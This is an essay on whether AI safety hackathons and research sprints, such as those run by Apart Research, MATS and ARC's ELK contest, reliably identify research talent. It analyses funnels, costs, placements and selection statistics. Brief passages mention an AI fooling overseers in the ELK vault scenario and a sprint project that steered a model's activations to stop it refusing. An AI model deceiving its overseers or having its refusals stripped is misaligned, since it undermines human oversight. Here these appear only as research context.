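# Hackathons and research sprints as a way to find AI safety researchers

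## What a research sprint is and what it would mean for one to find talent

A hackathon is a short event, often 24 to 48 hours long, in which individuals or teams build something and judges pick winners. A research sprint is a hackathon that produces a small piece of research, usually a short report with code. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Organisations in the field hold research sprints over weekends, partly for the research and partly to recruit, and open them to people with no record in the field. Teams with the best reports may be invited to a longer programme, and some entrants have gone on to jobs at safety organisations.

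Recruiting through a sprint means inferring people's research potential from a weekend's work. A good report could be a sign of that potential, but it could also mean that its writers work fast, already know the software and write well under pressure.

### One sprint, from entry to prize

In June 2026 Apart Research, a remote organisation that runs sprints and trains new AI safety researchers, held the Global South AI Safety Hackathon with local partners at 17 hubs across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* is a full account by one hub's organiser. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of 4 to 8 pages on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance, and they submitted 216 reports. On the Bengaluru hub's event page, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*,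 the hosts promised review by judges from safety organisations, universities and policy institutions, $1,000 for the winning team, and a possible invitation to Apart's fellowship for the best teams.

Six teams won and seven more received honourable mentions. The organisers divided the six winning places by region (three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific, one for Africa), so a prize meant that a report was among the best in its region, but not necessarily among the six highest scorers overall. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a biosecurity sprint two months earlier, in which more than 40 judges would score the entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation, and the prizes would total $6,000.

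Much of the selection in Bogotá happened before judging. The organiser added a question to Apart's registration form asking what problem the applicant would work on and how they would start. About 179 people applied for about 40 places. The organiser accepted around 60, favouring people who had already engaged with AI safety. Of these, 33 turned up on the Friday, and 25 of those submitted a report. An "open" sprint can therefore be fairly selective about whom it admits, and more than half of those admitted may never submit anything for the judges to score.

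Participants in a 48-hour sprint usually work far fewer than 48 hours, and some work much longer than others. *Join the AI testing hackathon this Friday*, an announcement for an early AI safety sprint, reports an average of 16 hours at the organisers' previous events and mentions a participant who won a prize while attending a retreat the same weekend. In Bogotá, 12 people stayed until five in the morning to finish. Judges who see only the reports cannot tell how many hours went into each one.

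Teams that win or place well can face a second filter. Under Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, invited teams have about two weeks to turn their entry into a polished blog post as their application to the Studio, a programme of four to six weeks for developing the project. The next stage is a fellowship of four to six months. Apart describes the whole process as "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit". These later stages affect how accurate the judging at a sprint has to be. If the judges overrate a team, Apart loses some weeks of support but has later chances to notice. An underrated team doesn't advance, and nobody is likely to discover the mistake unless its members enter again.

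### Product hackathons, work tests, work trials and fellowships

Most hackathons produce a product. *How to organize a hackathon* (Nolte, Pe-Than and colleagues, 2020) gives a model timetable for an entrepreneurial event of 100 to 150 people, with three rounds of pitch training over the last two days, then final pitches before a jury and an online audience vote. Prizes range from gadgets to start-up coaching. The criteria for one MIT Media Lab hackathon include the product's design and how complete and polished the prototype is, with discretionary points for a "wow factor". The top award is a $50,000 venture prize. In a research sprint, the judges mark a written report, which, unlike a product, can still be good research if the method did not work.

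Entrants do not always know which kind of event they have joined. AI Safety México, which ran the hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara for the June sprint, held a three-hour rehearsal on the first day and found that many people had arrived with an "industry MVP mindset". (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that a company can ship.) Mentors then steered the teams towards research questions. Without the rehearsal, some teams would presumably have scored badly for misreading the assignment, even if they were able to do research.

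A work test is a set task resembling the job, which each applicant does alone and graders mark to a common standard. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship in which mentors choose the fellows they supervise, gives some applicants a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. Everyone gets the same problem, so their scores can be compared directly, unlike those of sprint teams, which may have written about topics as different as drone attacks and refusals in language models. The drawback for the employer is that applicants never have to come up with the question themselves.

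A work trial is a period of paid work with the team, from days to months, before a decision to hire. It resembles the job more closely than anything else here and requires the most from both sides. A fellowship is a funded, mentored research placement of some weeks or months, often a step towards a job. The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* page also lists extensions of 6 to 12 months. Fellowships train people as well as screen them, so when a former fellow does well, some of the credit belongs to the fellowship. This makes it harder to judge how much credit belongs to the sprint that led there.

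### What Apart claims and what the sceptics say

Apart argues first that sprints are easy to enter. A physicist or software engineer with a job and a family cannot easily move abroad for a three-month fellowship to find out whether AI safety suits them, but can spare a weekend. Apart then selects people based on what they produce, an approach it calls "rigorous output-based filtering" and says puts "meritocratic project work over prior credentials". These quotations come from an appeal to donors, which naturally focuses on the people for whom the route worked. The appeal includes placement numbers and some striking careers, but no comparison with entrants whom Apart turned away.

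The sceptics are a looser group, and they mostly have ordinary hackathons in mind. Their complaints include speed and tools. In *On hackathons*, a student blogger describes the classic bottleneck as how much code a person could write in about 24 hours, with the idea coming second, but thinks AI coding tools have since reversed this. Yan (2021), in *How to Win a Data Hackathon (Hacklytics 2021)*, concluded that teams had stood out through ready-made data, pre-trained models, good interfaces and working deployments, rather than by training custom machine learning models. More recently, in *Are hackathons still worth doing?*, a former mentor and judge who posts as kwar13 complained that judging had mostly become "judging the quality of tool they used".

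*7 Ways to Improve the Hackathon*, from the American engineering society ASME, points out that teams are judged entirely on one short presentation, by judges who tire as the hours go by. *Hackathons are broken*, by a frequent entrant, describes teams that drop the working parts of their project, fake the numbers, and pitch to judges who came only for the presentations.

These sources are a few blog posts, a forum thread and an advice column, so they show what can go wrong but give little idea of how often. Some of the criticism also doesn't apply to written reports, which judges can read at their own pace. But the biosecurity judges were to score entries on four criteria, including clarity of presentation, and a team that already knows the standard software will get further in a weekend than one that has to learn it.

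The two sides also judge a weekend's output against different standards. Apart compares it with a CV, while the sceptics compare it with what a good judge would say after watching the person work for a year. Both could be right, because a weekend report could easily measure research ability better than a CV and still measure it poorly.

### Attracting people, testing interest and measuring ability

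A sprint can help an organisation find researchers by attracting people who would not otherwise have had contact with the field, letting them find out whether they like the work, and measuring how good they are at it. Success at the first two is no evidence of how well the sprint does the third.

Sprints have a good record of attracting people. The Bogotá event had more than four applicants for each place, even though the city had few AI safety researchers and the organiser had started work only six weeks earlier. In Mexico, 106 people registered and 65 came, none of whom had previously published or done research in AI safety.

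It is harder to tell whether a sprint tests interest. Of the 33 people who came on the first day in Bogotá, 16 answered Apart's survey afterwards. Fifteen said that they were significantly more interested in AI safety, and 14 that they were now trying to move into it. The organiser rightly advises caution about the last figure, since people who had left by Sunday were probably less likely to answer. A real test of interest should reveal that some people aren't interested, and those who left may have been among them. But they may also have left for other reasons. A national election fell on the Sunday, the opening session went badly, and one strong participant reportedly dropped out partly because he could not tell whom to team up with. Still, nine of the 16 were already continuing their project or starting related work, which is better evidence of interest than saying they were interested.

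The same event provides very little evidence of entrants' ability. Six of the 11 projects from the Bogotá hub placed in the top fifth of all 216 submissions, against two of 21 from New Delhi. Bogotá may have had abler entrants, but it had also selected them using an extra question, and it had mentors on hand all weekend, which the organiser believed no other hub did. The organiser concludes that newcomers "produced globally recognized research in a weekend", but the recognition came from the sprint's own judges. Only the later work of the entrants, including those who won no prize, could show whether those judges were right.

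### Four numbers for judging a selection method

Researchers who study hiring have standard measures for this. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose 100 people enter a sprint, each works alone, and each gets a score.

*Correlation* describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect step). We can split the 100 entrants evenly into high and low scorers, and again by years of programming experience. If 35 of the 50 more experienced people are high scorers, and 15 of the 50 less experienced, the correlation between the two splits is 35/50 − 15/50 = 0.4. Using full scores instead of halves makes the calculation longer, but the meaning is the same. A result like this would be some evidence for the sceptics' view.

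*Reliability* is how consistent a score would be if other judges marked the work or the person tried again. Suppose a second panel marks the same 100 reports without seeing the first panel's scores. If its top 50 contains 40 of the first panel's top 50 and 10 from the first panel's bottom half, the reliability is 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.6. Twenty people have changed halves because different judges read their reports. The rankings would probably change more if everyone did another sprint on a new topic.

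*Predictive validity* is how strongly a selection score correlates with later performance, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a sprint ranks 100 participants, and two years later experienced researchers rate everyone's work. If 30 of the sprint's top 50 and 20 of its bottom 50 are in the better half of those ratings, the predictive validity is 30/50 − 20/50 = 0.2. Sorting people by coin toss would put about 25 of the better half in each group, giving a validity near zero.

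*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is useful when the outcome is yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen non-success, and guessing would give 0.5. Suppose that 20 of the 100 become researchers whom a safety organisation would gladly hire and 80 do not. Pairing each success with each non-success makes 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the success had the higher sprint score in 1,040 of them, the AUC is 1,040/1,600 = 0.65. This describes about the same modest link as a validity of 0.2, though it looks far more impressive because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but a validity of 0.

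A modest link can still be useful. With an AUC of 0.65, and scores that follow a bell curve in both groups, the ten highest scorers would include about four of the 20 future researchers, while ten people chosen at random would include about two. An organiser who picked only the top ten would still miss the other 16 or so.

To work out a sprint's predictive validity, or an AUC like the one above, you need to know what became of the people who scored badly, and sprint organisers seldom do. Apart says that it used to track only limited data on participants at its local sites and is working to improve this.

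### MATS and its selection analysis

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a useful comparison because it has kept records on its applicants through several rounds, including test scores and mentors' later ratings of those who got in. MATS (2026) describes selection for its summer 2026 programme, which had about 2,200 applicants. In the first stage, applicants gave their background and chose research tracks, and a large language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. In the second stage, language models scored the rest against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work, research skills made up half of the combined score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Research experience counted for less the further it was from the work on offer. Roughly the top 600 went on to the third stage, where they applied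 to "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors ranked their applicants, sometimes after interviews and work tests. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, and put around 63 more people on a waiting list.

That description belongs to a set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, that MATS used to review the summer round and plan the autumn one. The set has no named author and has not been peer reviewed. It uses anonymised records, and the analyst is open about its defects. Before the run, the analyst caught a software bug that would have silently emptied the columns recording whom the mentors had ranked. The analyst made no general correction for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent findings will be due to chance, and relied instead on whether a result recurred in several cohorts.

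Many of the samples are small. The summer-round analysis in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares the combined score with an outside take-home test for 87 people. The correlation was 0.05, with an uncertainty range of −0.17 to 0.26, so the true figure could be zero or about as large as the invented validity above. Another comparison includes only 14 applicants. Because the summer fellows had barely started, the main outcome in this analysis is whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. The scoring agreed with the mentors' choices, but this outcome cannot show whether the mentors chose well. For that, the analysis relies on ratings from four earlier cohorts, whose applicant pools differed from this one.

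MATS's official pages confirm only some of this. The summer 2026 page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors but not the number of applicants. The winter 2027 application page describes a similar three-stage process and does not mention the analysis. It still lists assessments of research taste and technical implementation, although the May analysis recommended giving less weight to CodeSignal, a commercial coding test whose scores showed no relation to mentors' ratings. MATS does not say whether the winter assessment uses the same test. The findings that recur across three or four cohorts deserve some trust as an organisation's honest review of its own records, but those based on 14 people are tentative.

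## How AI safety organisations recruit through sprints

MATS begins its selection with an application form, whereas Apart Research begins with a weekend sprint and chooses whom to support based on what participants produce. In its November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart says that a hackathon with more than 300 people costs about $12,500, or roughly $40 each. A place in the Studio, the next stage, costs about $1,000, and the fellowship that follows costs about $5,000. Apart can therefore afford to admit almost anyone for the weekend but has to be selective afterwards.

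### From 5,000 participants to 30 placements

By November 2025 Apart had run 45 events, drawn more than 5,000 participants and received 485 reports from them. It had supported 45 people in the Studio since December 2024 and 105 fellows since 2023, and it counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. That is about one report for every ten participants, one fellow for every 48 and one placement for every 167.

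The counts behind these ratios cover different periods and groups of people, so the ratios are not pass rates. The Studio opened two years after Apart's first sprint, so many of the 5,000 never had the chance to enter it. Apart had about 1,250 participants by early 2024. Assuming the others arrived at a steady rate after that, about 1,950 people entered sprints during the Studio's first year. The 45 would be a little over 2 per cent of that group, compared with 0.9 per cent of the 5,000.

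Some of Apart Research's 105 fellows may never have entered a sprint, because Apart runs two kinds of fellowship. In one, people bring a research direction from a hackathon. In the other, a partner organisation sets the research agenda and Apart recruits the fellows. The 30 placements may also include people who were never fellows, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 29 per cent of fellows found jobs.

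The number of reports is the oddest figure. Apart Research published earlier totals in two funding requests, one in 2023 for more sprints and one from around the start of 2024 for general funding.

| Date of count | Events | Participants | Reports | Participants per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 900+ | 168 | 5 |
| Early 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 6 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 10 |

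Between the last two counts, Apart gained about 3,750 participants but only 276 reports, or one report for every 14 people. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that at a sprint on AI manipulation in January 2026, more than 500 participants submitted 70 projects, or one for every seven. The more likely explanation for the difference is that Apart's two totals for November 2025 don't cover the same period, though perhaps far fewer people finished their projects in the years between the counts. Apart gives both totals under a heading that runs only to June 2025, with a note that it updated the numbers in November, and it may have updated only the participants. It has reused a figure before. Both of the earlier funding requests give the same survey result, a rise of 9.15 points in participants' own estimates of how likely they were to work in AI safety, although Apart had gained about 350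 participants in between.

Most of Apart's 5,000 participants did not hand in a report. Even if every report had five authors, the largest team that Apart allowed at one of its events, the 485 reports would account for fewer than half of them. Much of the filtering therefore happens before judging, when people fail to finish, although Apart says that it filters people by their output.

Apart's fellowship has grown roughly in line with its sprints. It had taken on 24 fellows when it had about 1,250 sprint participants, or one for every 52, and the later ratio is one for every 48. These ratios depend on funding as well as talent. Apart told donors that it was working at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants without more money. A team that gets no further may therefore have been good enough, so not being taken on by Apart is only weak evidence against a candidate.

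### The written follow-up is a second test

Teams have two weeks to write the blog post they use to apply to the Studio, and Apart Research expects "a meaningful improvement" on the weekend's version. Apart tells them to find the most similar earlier work, explain how theirs differs, and ask why nobody has already done it. They can also add an uncertainty analysis, more samples, limitations and open questions. Apart advises against trying to improve the method, because teams that do so will probably take on too much.

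A weekend leaves little time for any of this. A team that was simply quick now has to show that it knows what others have done and how far to trust its own result. However, much of the advice is about presentation: less jargon, better plots, diagrams, and a concise account of the problem and solution. Apart says the post helps it judge how clearly applicants write. Judges at the biosecurity sprint were already asked to score entries for clarity, so to some extent the second test rewards the same skill as the first and will miss the same mistakes. A slow and careful team can use the extra fortnight to catch up only if it did well enough at the weekend to be invited.

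The follow-up also tests interest, probably better than a survey does, because giving up evenings for two more weeks shows more commitment than ticking a box on Sunday night. Apart tells teams they have no obligation to continue after publishing, and every member who wants a place in the Studio has to fill in the form personally. But people also drop out because of exams or a demanding job, and Apart cannot easily distinguish them from those who lost interest.

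In the Studio, Apart's staff see people work over several weeks. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes on-demand feedback sessions with staff and short weekly progress forms. Apart may then invite the teams whose proposals best suit the fellowship. It seems to have wanted a stage like this before the Studio opened in 2024. In its request from early that year, Apart listed poor selection of fellows among the likely causes of failure, meaning fellows who lacked the right skills or could not take part for practical reasons. It proposed to look harder at the research and collaboration skills that people showed during the sprint and "during an initial trial phase".

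By the time Apart offers someone a fellowship, it has seen a weekend report, usually a rewritten version, and several weeks of work. This is a sensible way to choose fellows, but it makes the sprint harder to assess, because the fellows' success may be mostly due to selection during the Studio.

### Sprints and contests for other employers

Some organisations use sprints to find people for themselves. In March 2024 METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, held the Code Red Hackathon with Apart Research. Entrants wrote tasks for testing AI models, such as building a system that monitors a seller's website and sends a notification when computer chips are in stock. According to Apart's announcement, a good idea earned $20 and a good specification, which took two to six hours, earned $200. For a working version, METR would pay three times what a professional would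 earn for doing the task, plus a bonus, so a task that takes a software engineer ten hours could earn up to $4,500. Entrants had to have a person work through the whole task with the exact materials and tools, then try it on a simple AI agent.

This comes close to a work test, because METR develops such tasks itself and could see whether an entrant's task was clear, free of errors and hard to cheat. But it was less uniform than a work test. Entrants could pick an idea from METR's database or invent their own. The organisers also encouraged them to draft a specification or start on the implementation before the weekend, so two equally good submissions could have taken very different amounts of time.

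Apart said in its November 2025 appeal that Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff "largely due to an Apart hackathon project", but did not name the event. The task hackathon is the most likely one, since Apart also says that it let METR commission hundreds of tasks "while identifying talent to hire". METR usually hires through some combination of a code screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person work trial. Jawhar's project may have replaced one of these steps or only won him an invitation to them. If he also took METR's tests, the hire shows that the project got METR's attention, but is weaker evidence about whether METR could have relied on the project alone.

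The prizes at the April 2026 biosecurity sprint included routes into two fellowships. The San Francisco event page, Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026), promises the top teams an invitation to the Apart Fellowship. The winners of each of the four tracks would also get a fast track to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) fellowship. CBAI sponsored the track on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the sponsors of all four tracks supplied mentors and judges, so they could see entrants' work directly. The organisers expected more than 100 teams, so a track winner would have had to beat about 25 others if the teams had spread evenly.

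BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, also offers a "project sprint", but it lasts ten weeks, according to the listing *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. People who accept a place can apply for grants towards computing costs. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of its technical course and considers others with equivalent knowledge. So it has already taught many of the entrants, and working fast is much less of an advantage over ten weeks than over two days.

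BlueDot's purpose is nonetheless partly to find people. It advertised on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board for someone to run the sprint, advise the best participants individually, and give them grants to help them change careers. That person would also build a review system that gives every submitter feedback and a "calibrated" quality rating. If BlueDot keeps the low ratings as well as the high ones and later finds out what those people did, it could calculate the ratings' predictive validity. There seem to be no published figures yet on how many of its entrants found jobs.

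The clearest case of recruiting by contest dates from early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person organisation, offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Entrants imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, and had to propose a way to train it that rewarded telling the truth about a theft more than fooling the people watching the cameras. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires".

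The ELK contest lasted for weeks, longer than a sprint, and Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Entrants could ask naive questions, which he thought was close to what ARC needed. He wrote that much of what makes a good hire in such a young field is the ability to keep asking such questions until the answers make sense, although a technical background mattered too.

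In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Karnofsky would also have received $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. He was not an alignment researcher, so this may be a sign that the contest could recognise good ideas from outsiders, but he had read a draft of the problem and asked its writers questions before anyone else saw it. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. That would pay for about 22 of Apart's hackathons, though every proposal was about the problem ARC was working on. ARC's announcements list prizes but not hires, so they don't show whether the contest achieved ARC's aim. Even a winner who later joined ARC might have applied without the contest.

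### What a weekend costs

Apart's figure of $12,500 for more than 300 people looks low compared with its earlier costs. In 2023 it asked for $50,000 to run five hackathons: $35,000 for a manager, $10,000 for prizes and the rest for marketing, software and travel. Its events then had about 70 participants each, which works out at about $140 a person, more than three times as much. A remote sprint needs one website, one set of speakers and one organising team whether 70 people come or 300. Apart says it could take two or three times as many participants for little more money.

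Local hubs cost more. The Bogotá hub spent about $3,430, nearly half of it on food. That comes to about $104 for each of the 33 people who came and $310 for each of the 11 reports they finished. Those figures exclude the prizes, judging and online platform, which Apart paid for centrally, and the labour of the organiser, who worked unpaid on nights and weekends around a full-time job. He thought his time limited the event more than money or talent did. If all 17 hubs of that sprint had spent as much as Bogotá, they would have cost about $58,000 together, so Apart's $12,500 must be for a mostly remote event.

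A hub costs more but produces more finished work. Three-quarters of participants at the Bogotá house submitted something, a far higher rate than Apart's global totals imply, though this may partly be because the organiser had chosen them from 179 applicants.

At the prices Apart now quotes, its 45 events, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would have cost about $1.13 million, or $38,000 for each of the 30 placements. This estimate assumes that today's prices applied throughout and that every placement was due to Apart, and neither is likely to be quite true. The weekend sprints account for about half of the total. A sprint costs little per entrant, but so few entrants go on to a job that the sprints cost as much per placement as the fellowships.

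### Who enters and who is left out

Apart aims its sprints at experienced scientists and engineers, but beginners also take part. Of the 13 people at the Bogotá hub who answered a survey before the event, two had published work on AI safety, and nine had at most taken a course or read about the field. The sprint on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew teams from 26 countries. By April 2026, Kamil, who runs operations at Apart, counted more than 55 events and 7,000 participants, about 2,000 more participants than five months earlier.

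Still, some people find it harder than others to free up a weekend. The San Francisco site of the biosecurity sprint was open from ten in the morning until eight at night on both days. A parent without childcare, a nurse on weekend shifts or someone who keeps the Sabbath would struggle to attend. Apart reduces the problem by letting people join remotely, and it has welcomed partial participation at some events. But partial participants compete for the same prizes as people who work through the night, and the judges see only the reports. The Bogotá hub helped people from other cities attend by spending about $300 on their travel and letting them sleep in the house it had rented.

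The later stages exclude more people, because a weekend is much easier to spare than four to six months. Apart's fellowship is remote, so fellows don't have to move. But in early 2024 Apart asked for money to pay 30 fellows $1,000 each over six months, and about $170 a month can't replace a salary. A software engineer with a family could win the sprint and still have to turn down the fellowship. Apart itself worried about choosing fellows who could not take part "for logistical reasons". If it responds by choosing people with more free time, its job will be easier, but it will be selecting for availability instead of research ability.

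Karnofsky wrote that ARC feared losing good candidates who ruled themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed, and hoped that a contest open to naive questions would help. Prizes can also put people off. The AI Alignment Prize, a written contest that ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to a short history on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time. One participant suggested that beginners had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. He had felt that way himself in the second round.

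If he was right, a contest's results can drive able people away. This would matter for sprints too, because Apart's later stages are open mainly to people who do well, and a beginner who places in the bottom half may conclude after 16 hours of research that it isn't for them.

### The placement stories

Apart's strongest evidence that sprints find researchers is the careers of individual people. Its appeal to donors describes five besides Jawhar's. Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, a safety organisation, and says that his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security. Prithvi Shahani used his portfolio of work to get a job at the AI company Anthropic. Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, went on to lead research at Martian, an AI company, and to write five papers. Luke Marks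 became a research fellow at Anthropic and estimates that Apart's fellowship saved him one and a half to two years.

This list shows that someone can go from a weekend sprint to a research job. It doesn't show that the sprint's judges picked these people because of their ability, or how often they missed others who were just as able.

In most of the stories, the fellowship also gets some of the credit. Majid and Marks both point to it directly, and Quirke had months of support before he became a research lead. In Jawhar's case, Apart credits the sprint project itself. The comments on Apart's 2023 funding request include another such case. Renan Araujo had run a governance sprint for roughly 30 people for Condor Camp, a programme that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian students. One participant led a team, won an honorary prize, and used the project to get into a fellowship. But this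 participant had already been through Condor Camp, and Araujo says the sprint "reactivated" them.

Apart chose these examples from among more than 5,000 participants, and they have no comparison group. It is hard to guess what similar people would have done without Apart, because anyone who gives up a weekend for AI safety is already more likely than most to end up working in it. If one entrant in 100 would have found a job in the field without any help (an invented figure), that would be 50 people out of 5,000. Apart claims 30 placements, so all of those people might have found jobs anyway. If the true figure were one in 1,000, only about five people would have found jobs without help, and most of the placements would look like Apart's doing.

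The stories also leave out the people who did not win. In 2023 a donor suggested that Apart track participants' careers over time. Apart's founder, Esben Kran, replied that it hadn't had the capacity, "so it's not comprehensive data at all". More than two years later Apart was still working to improve its records of people at local sites. It expects better records to add to its successes, since organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it of several career changes that it had not counted. It may well be right, but any successful researchers whose sprint reports had received low scores would also be evidence against the accuracy of its judging.

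Papers are limited evidence in the same way. Apart's 105 fellows have produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, and one of them, a test for manipulative design in chatbots, was among the few papers chosen for a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Papers like this show that the people Apart selects can do publishable research with months of mentoring and several co-authors. They don't show what a fellow could do at the time of the sprint, and nobody knows how many papers the rejected teams would have written with the same help.

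Apart could estimate the effect of its support by following up the teams that narrowly received an invitation to continue and those that narrowly missed one. The judges would have rated both groups about equally, so later differences between them would mostly reflect Apart's support. To test the judging itself, Apart would also have to follow teams that scored much lower.

### Does having entered a sprint help an applicant?

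The summer 2026 application form for MATS asked people how they had engaged with AI safety, such as through structured courses or research programmes. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of engagement an applicant ticked predicted little better than chance whether any mentor's stream ranked them. Across 2,203 applicants, the AUC was 0.525, with an uncertainty range of 0.501 to 0.547. Among the 791 who reached the third stage of the empirical track, the AUC was 0.518, and its range included 0.5, the level expected by chance.

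The form also asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely each list matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15.1 per cent of applicants in the top fifth for this score and 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. Applicants who understood the field's concerns, or at least agreed with MATS about them, had a better chance than those who had only been through more of the field's programmes.

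The MATS analysis doesn't show whether sprints in particular help. It counts kinds of engagement, so attending one event and attending a dozen could count the same. MATS also could not separate individual programmes, because its form gave applicants who ticked "research program" the follow-up questions about courses, and gave those who ticked "structured course" the questions about research programmes. Only people who ticked both gave reliable answers about which ones they had attended. The outcome is also only a mentor's ranking, made before the person has done any work at MATS.

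The MATS analyst thinks this kind of count is too crude, since one substantial programme may be worth more than three superficial ones, and suggests instead asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. A sprint report would answer that question well. Kran said in 2023 that entrants regularly used their hackathon projects in applications to other programmes, as the Brazilian participant did. Selectors can then read the report themselves, regardless of where it placed in the sprint.

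## Which research abilities a weekend task can show

An employer who reads a sprint report wants to know how its writers would do in a research job. That job includes choosing a question, designing a test, building it, interpreting the result, changing course when something fails, writing up, and persisting for months. A weekend gives good evidence of some of these abilities and almost none of others.

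| Part of research | What 48 hours can show | What 48 hours cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether the team can find one it can answer by Sunday | Whether it can find one worth a year's work |
| Designing a test | Whether the test includes a sensible comparison | Whether the team can plan an experiment that takes weeks and allows only one attempt |
| Building it | Whether the team can get code running quickly | Whether a slow team lacks skill or just knows different tools |
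| Reading the result | Whether the claims match the numbers | Whether the team would catch an error that only a repeat would reveal |
| Changing course after failure | Whether the team can recover from a setback that costs a few hours | Whether its members would drop an idea after six months on it |
| Writing up | Whether the team can explain a small result clearly | Whether it can place a result among hundreds of earlier papers |
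| Persisting for months | Whether people finish what they began on Friday | Almost everything else |

Sprint reports are probably most useful as evidence of how well people interpret their own results. Interpreting a graph takes minutes, and judges can check the claims against the numbers. If a team tests one model on 40 questions and concludes that language models cannot reason, the mistake is not due to a lack of time.

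The design of a test is harder to judge fairly. At AI ATL, Georgia Tech's biggest AI hackathon, the university's AI safety student group ran a track on testing AI models for risky or interesting capabilities. Yixiong, who co-directs the group, lists DiALignment among the solid projects. Its team altered a language model's internal activity to steer it away from refusing requests, then measured how often it still refused. Readers of such a result would want to know whether the steering also damaged the model's other abilities. If a report leaves out that check, the team may not have thought of it, or may have thought of it too late to run it. Organisers could find out by asking every team to list the checks it had no time for.

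Sprint entrants usually choose their own question, but they have to do it quickly. Yixiong noticed that people usually settle on an idea by the end of the first day. They need to judge what will work by Sunday, whereas a researcher may read for a month before choosing a question and then has to work on it for a year.

Judges learn even less about how a team copes with failure. A report describes the final experiment but may leave out the ones the team dropped. Mentors who were in the room know more, so employers would benefit from asking them.

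### Maximum and typical performance

A weekend task can't show whether someone will persist for months. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, or what a person can do in a short, observed burst, from typical performance, or what the person does from day to day. Lee Cronbach drew this distinction for selection tests in the mid-twentieth century, and in 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended it to job performance.

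In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson set out the three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so the differences between people mostly reflect ability. Typical performance over months also depends on whether people start the work, how hard they try and whether they keep it up. Sackett and his co-authors thought of maximum and typical performance as two ends of a scale, with most situations somewhere in between.

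A sprint lies near the maximum end. Entrants know that judges will score them, they can win prizes, and the event ends on Sunday night. But nobody supervises them hour by hour, and about a quarter of the people who came to the Bogotá hub never submitted a report. So the results probably reflect how eager people were that weekend as well as their ability. That eagerness is different from the motivation to spend a third month on an experiment that keeps failing.

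Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli tested the distinction on two groups of cashiers, one of 635 and one of 735, from 12 supermarket chains (summarised in *Predicting Top Performance*, Xu's 2010 thesis on sushi chefs). One group had just started the job and the other was already doing it. The researchers compared the cashiers' speed and accuracy on a test sample of the job with their performance over four weeks of daily work. The correlation for speed was 0.14 in one group and 0.32 in the other. For accuracy, it was 0.11 and 0.17. The measures were highly reliable, so careless scoring cannot explain the low correlations.

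These correlations are weak for a test that resembled the job so closely. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 55 of every 100 cashiers in the faster half on the test were also in the faster half at the till, compared with 50 by chance. A correlation of 0.32 would mean about 60.

Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, estimated a correlation of 0.42 from a meta-analysis of studies of this kind, or about 64 in every 100 by the same calculation. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study, so the figure may not hold for AI safety research. Three features of the timing made no meaningful difference, which is a mild reason to doubt that extending a sprint from two days to four would bring it much closer to ordinary work.

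Beus and Whitman also found that ability is more strongly linked to maximum than to typical performance, which supports the case for sprints. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) reports a similar pattern among 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees: general mental ability was associated with higher maximum performance but not with higher typical performance. A sprint could therefore be a fair test of ability and still a poor guide to what someone will produce over a year.

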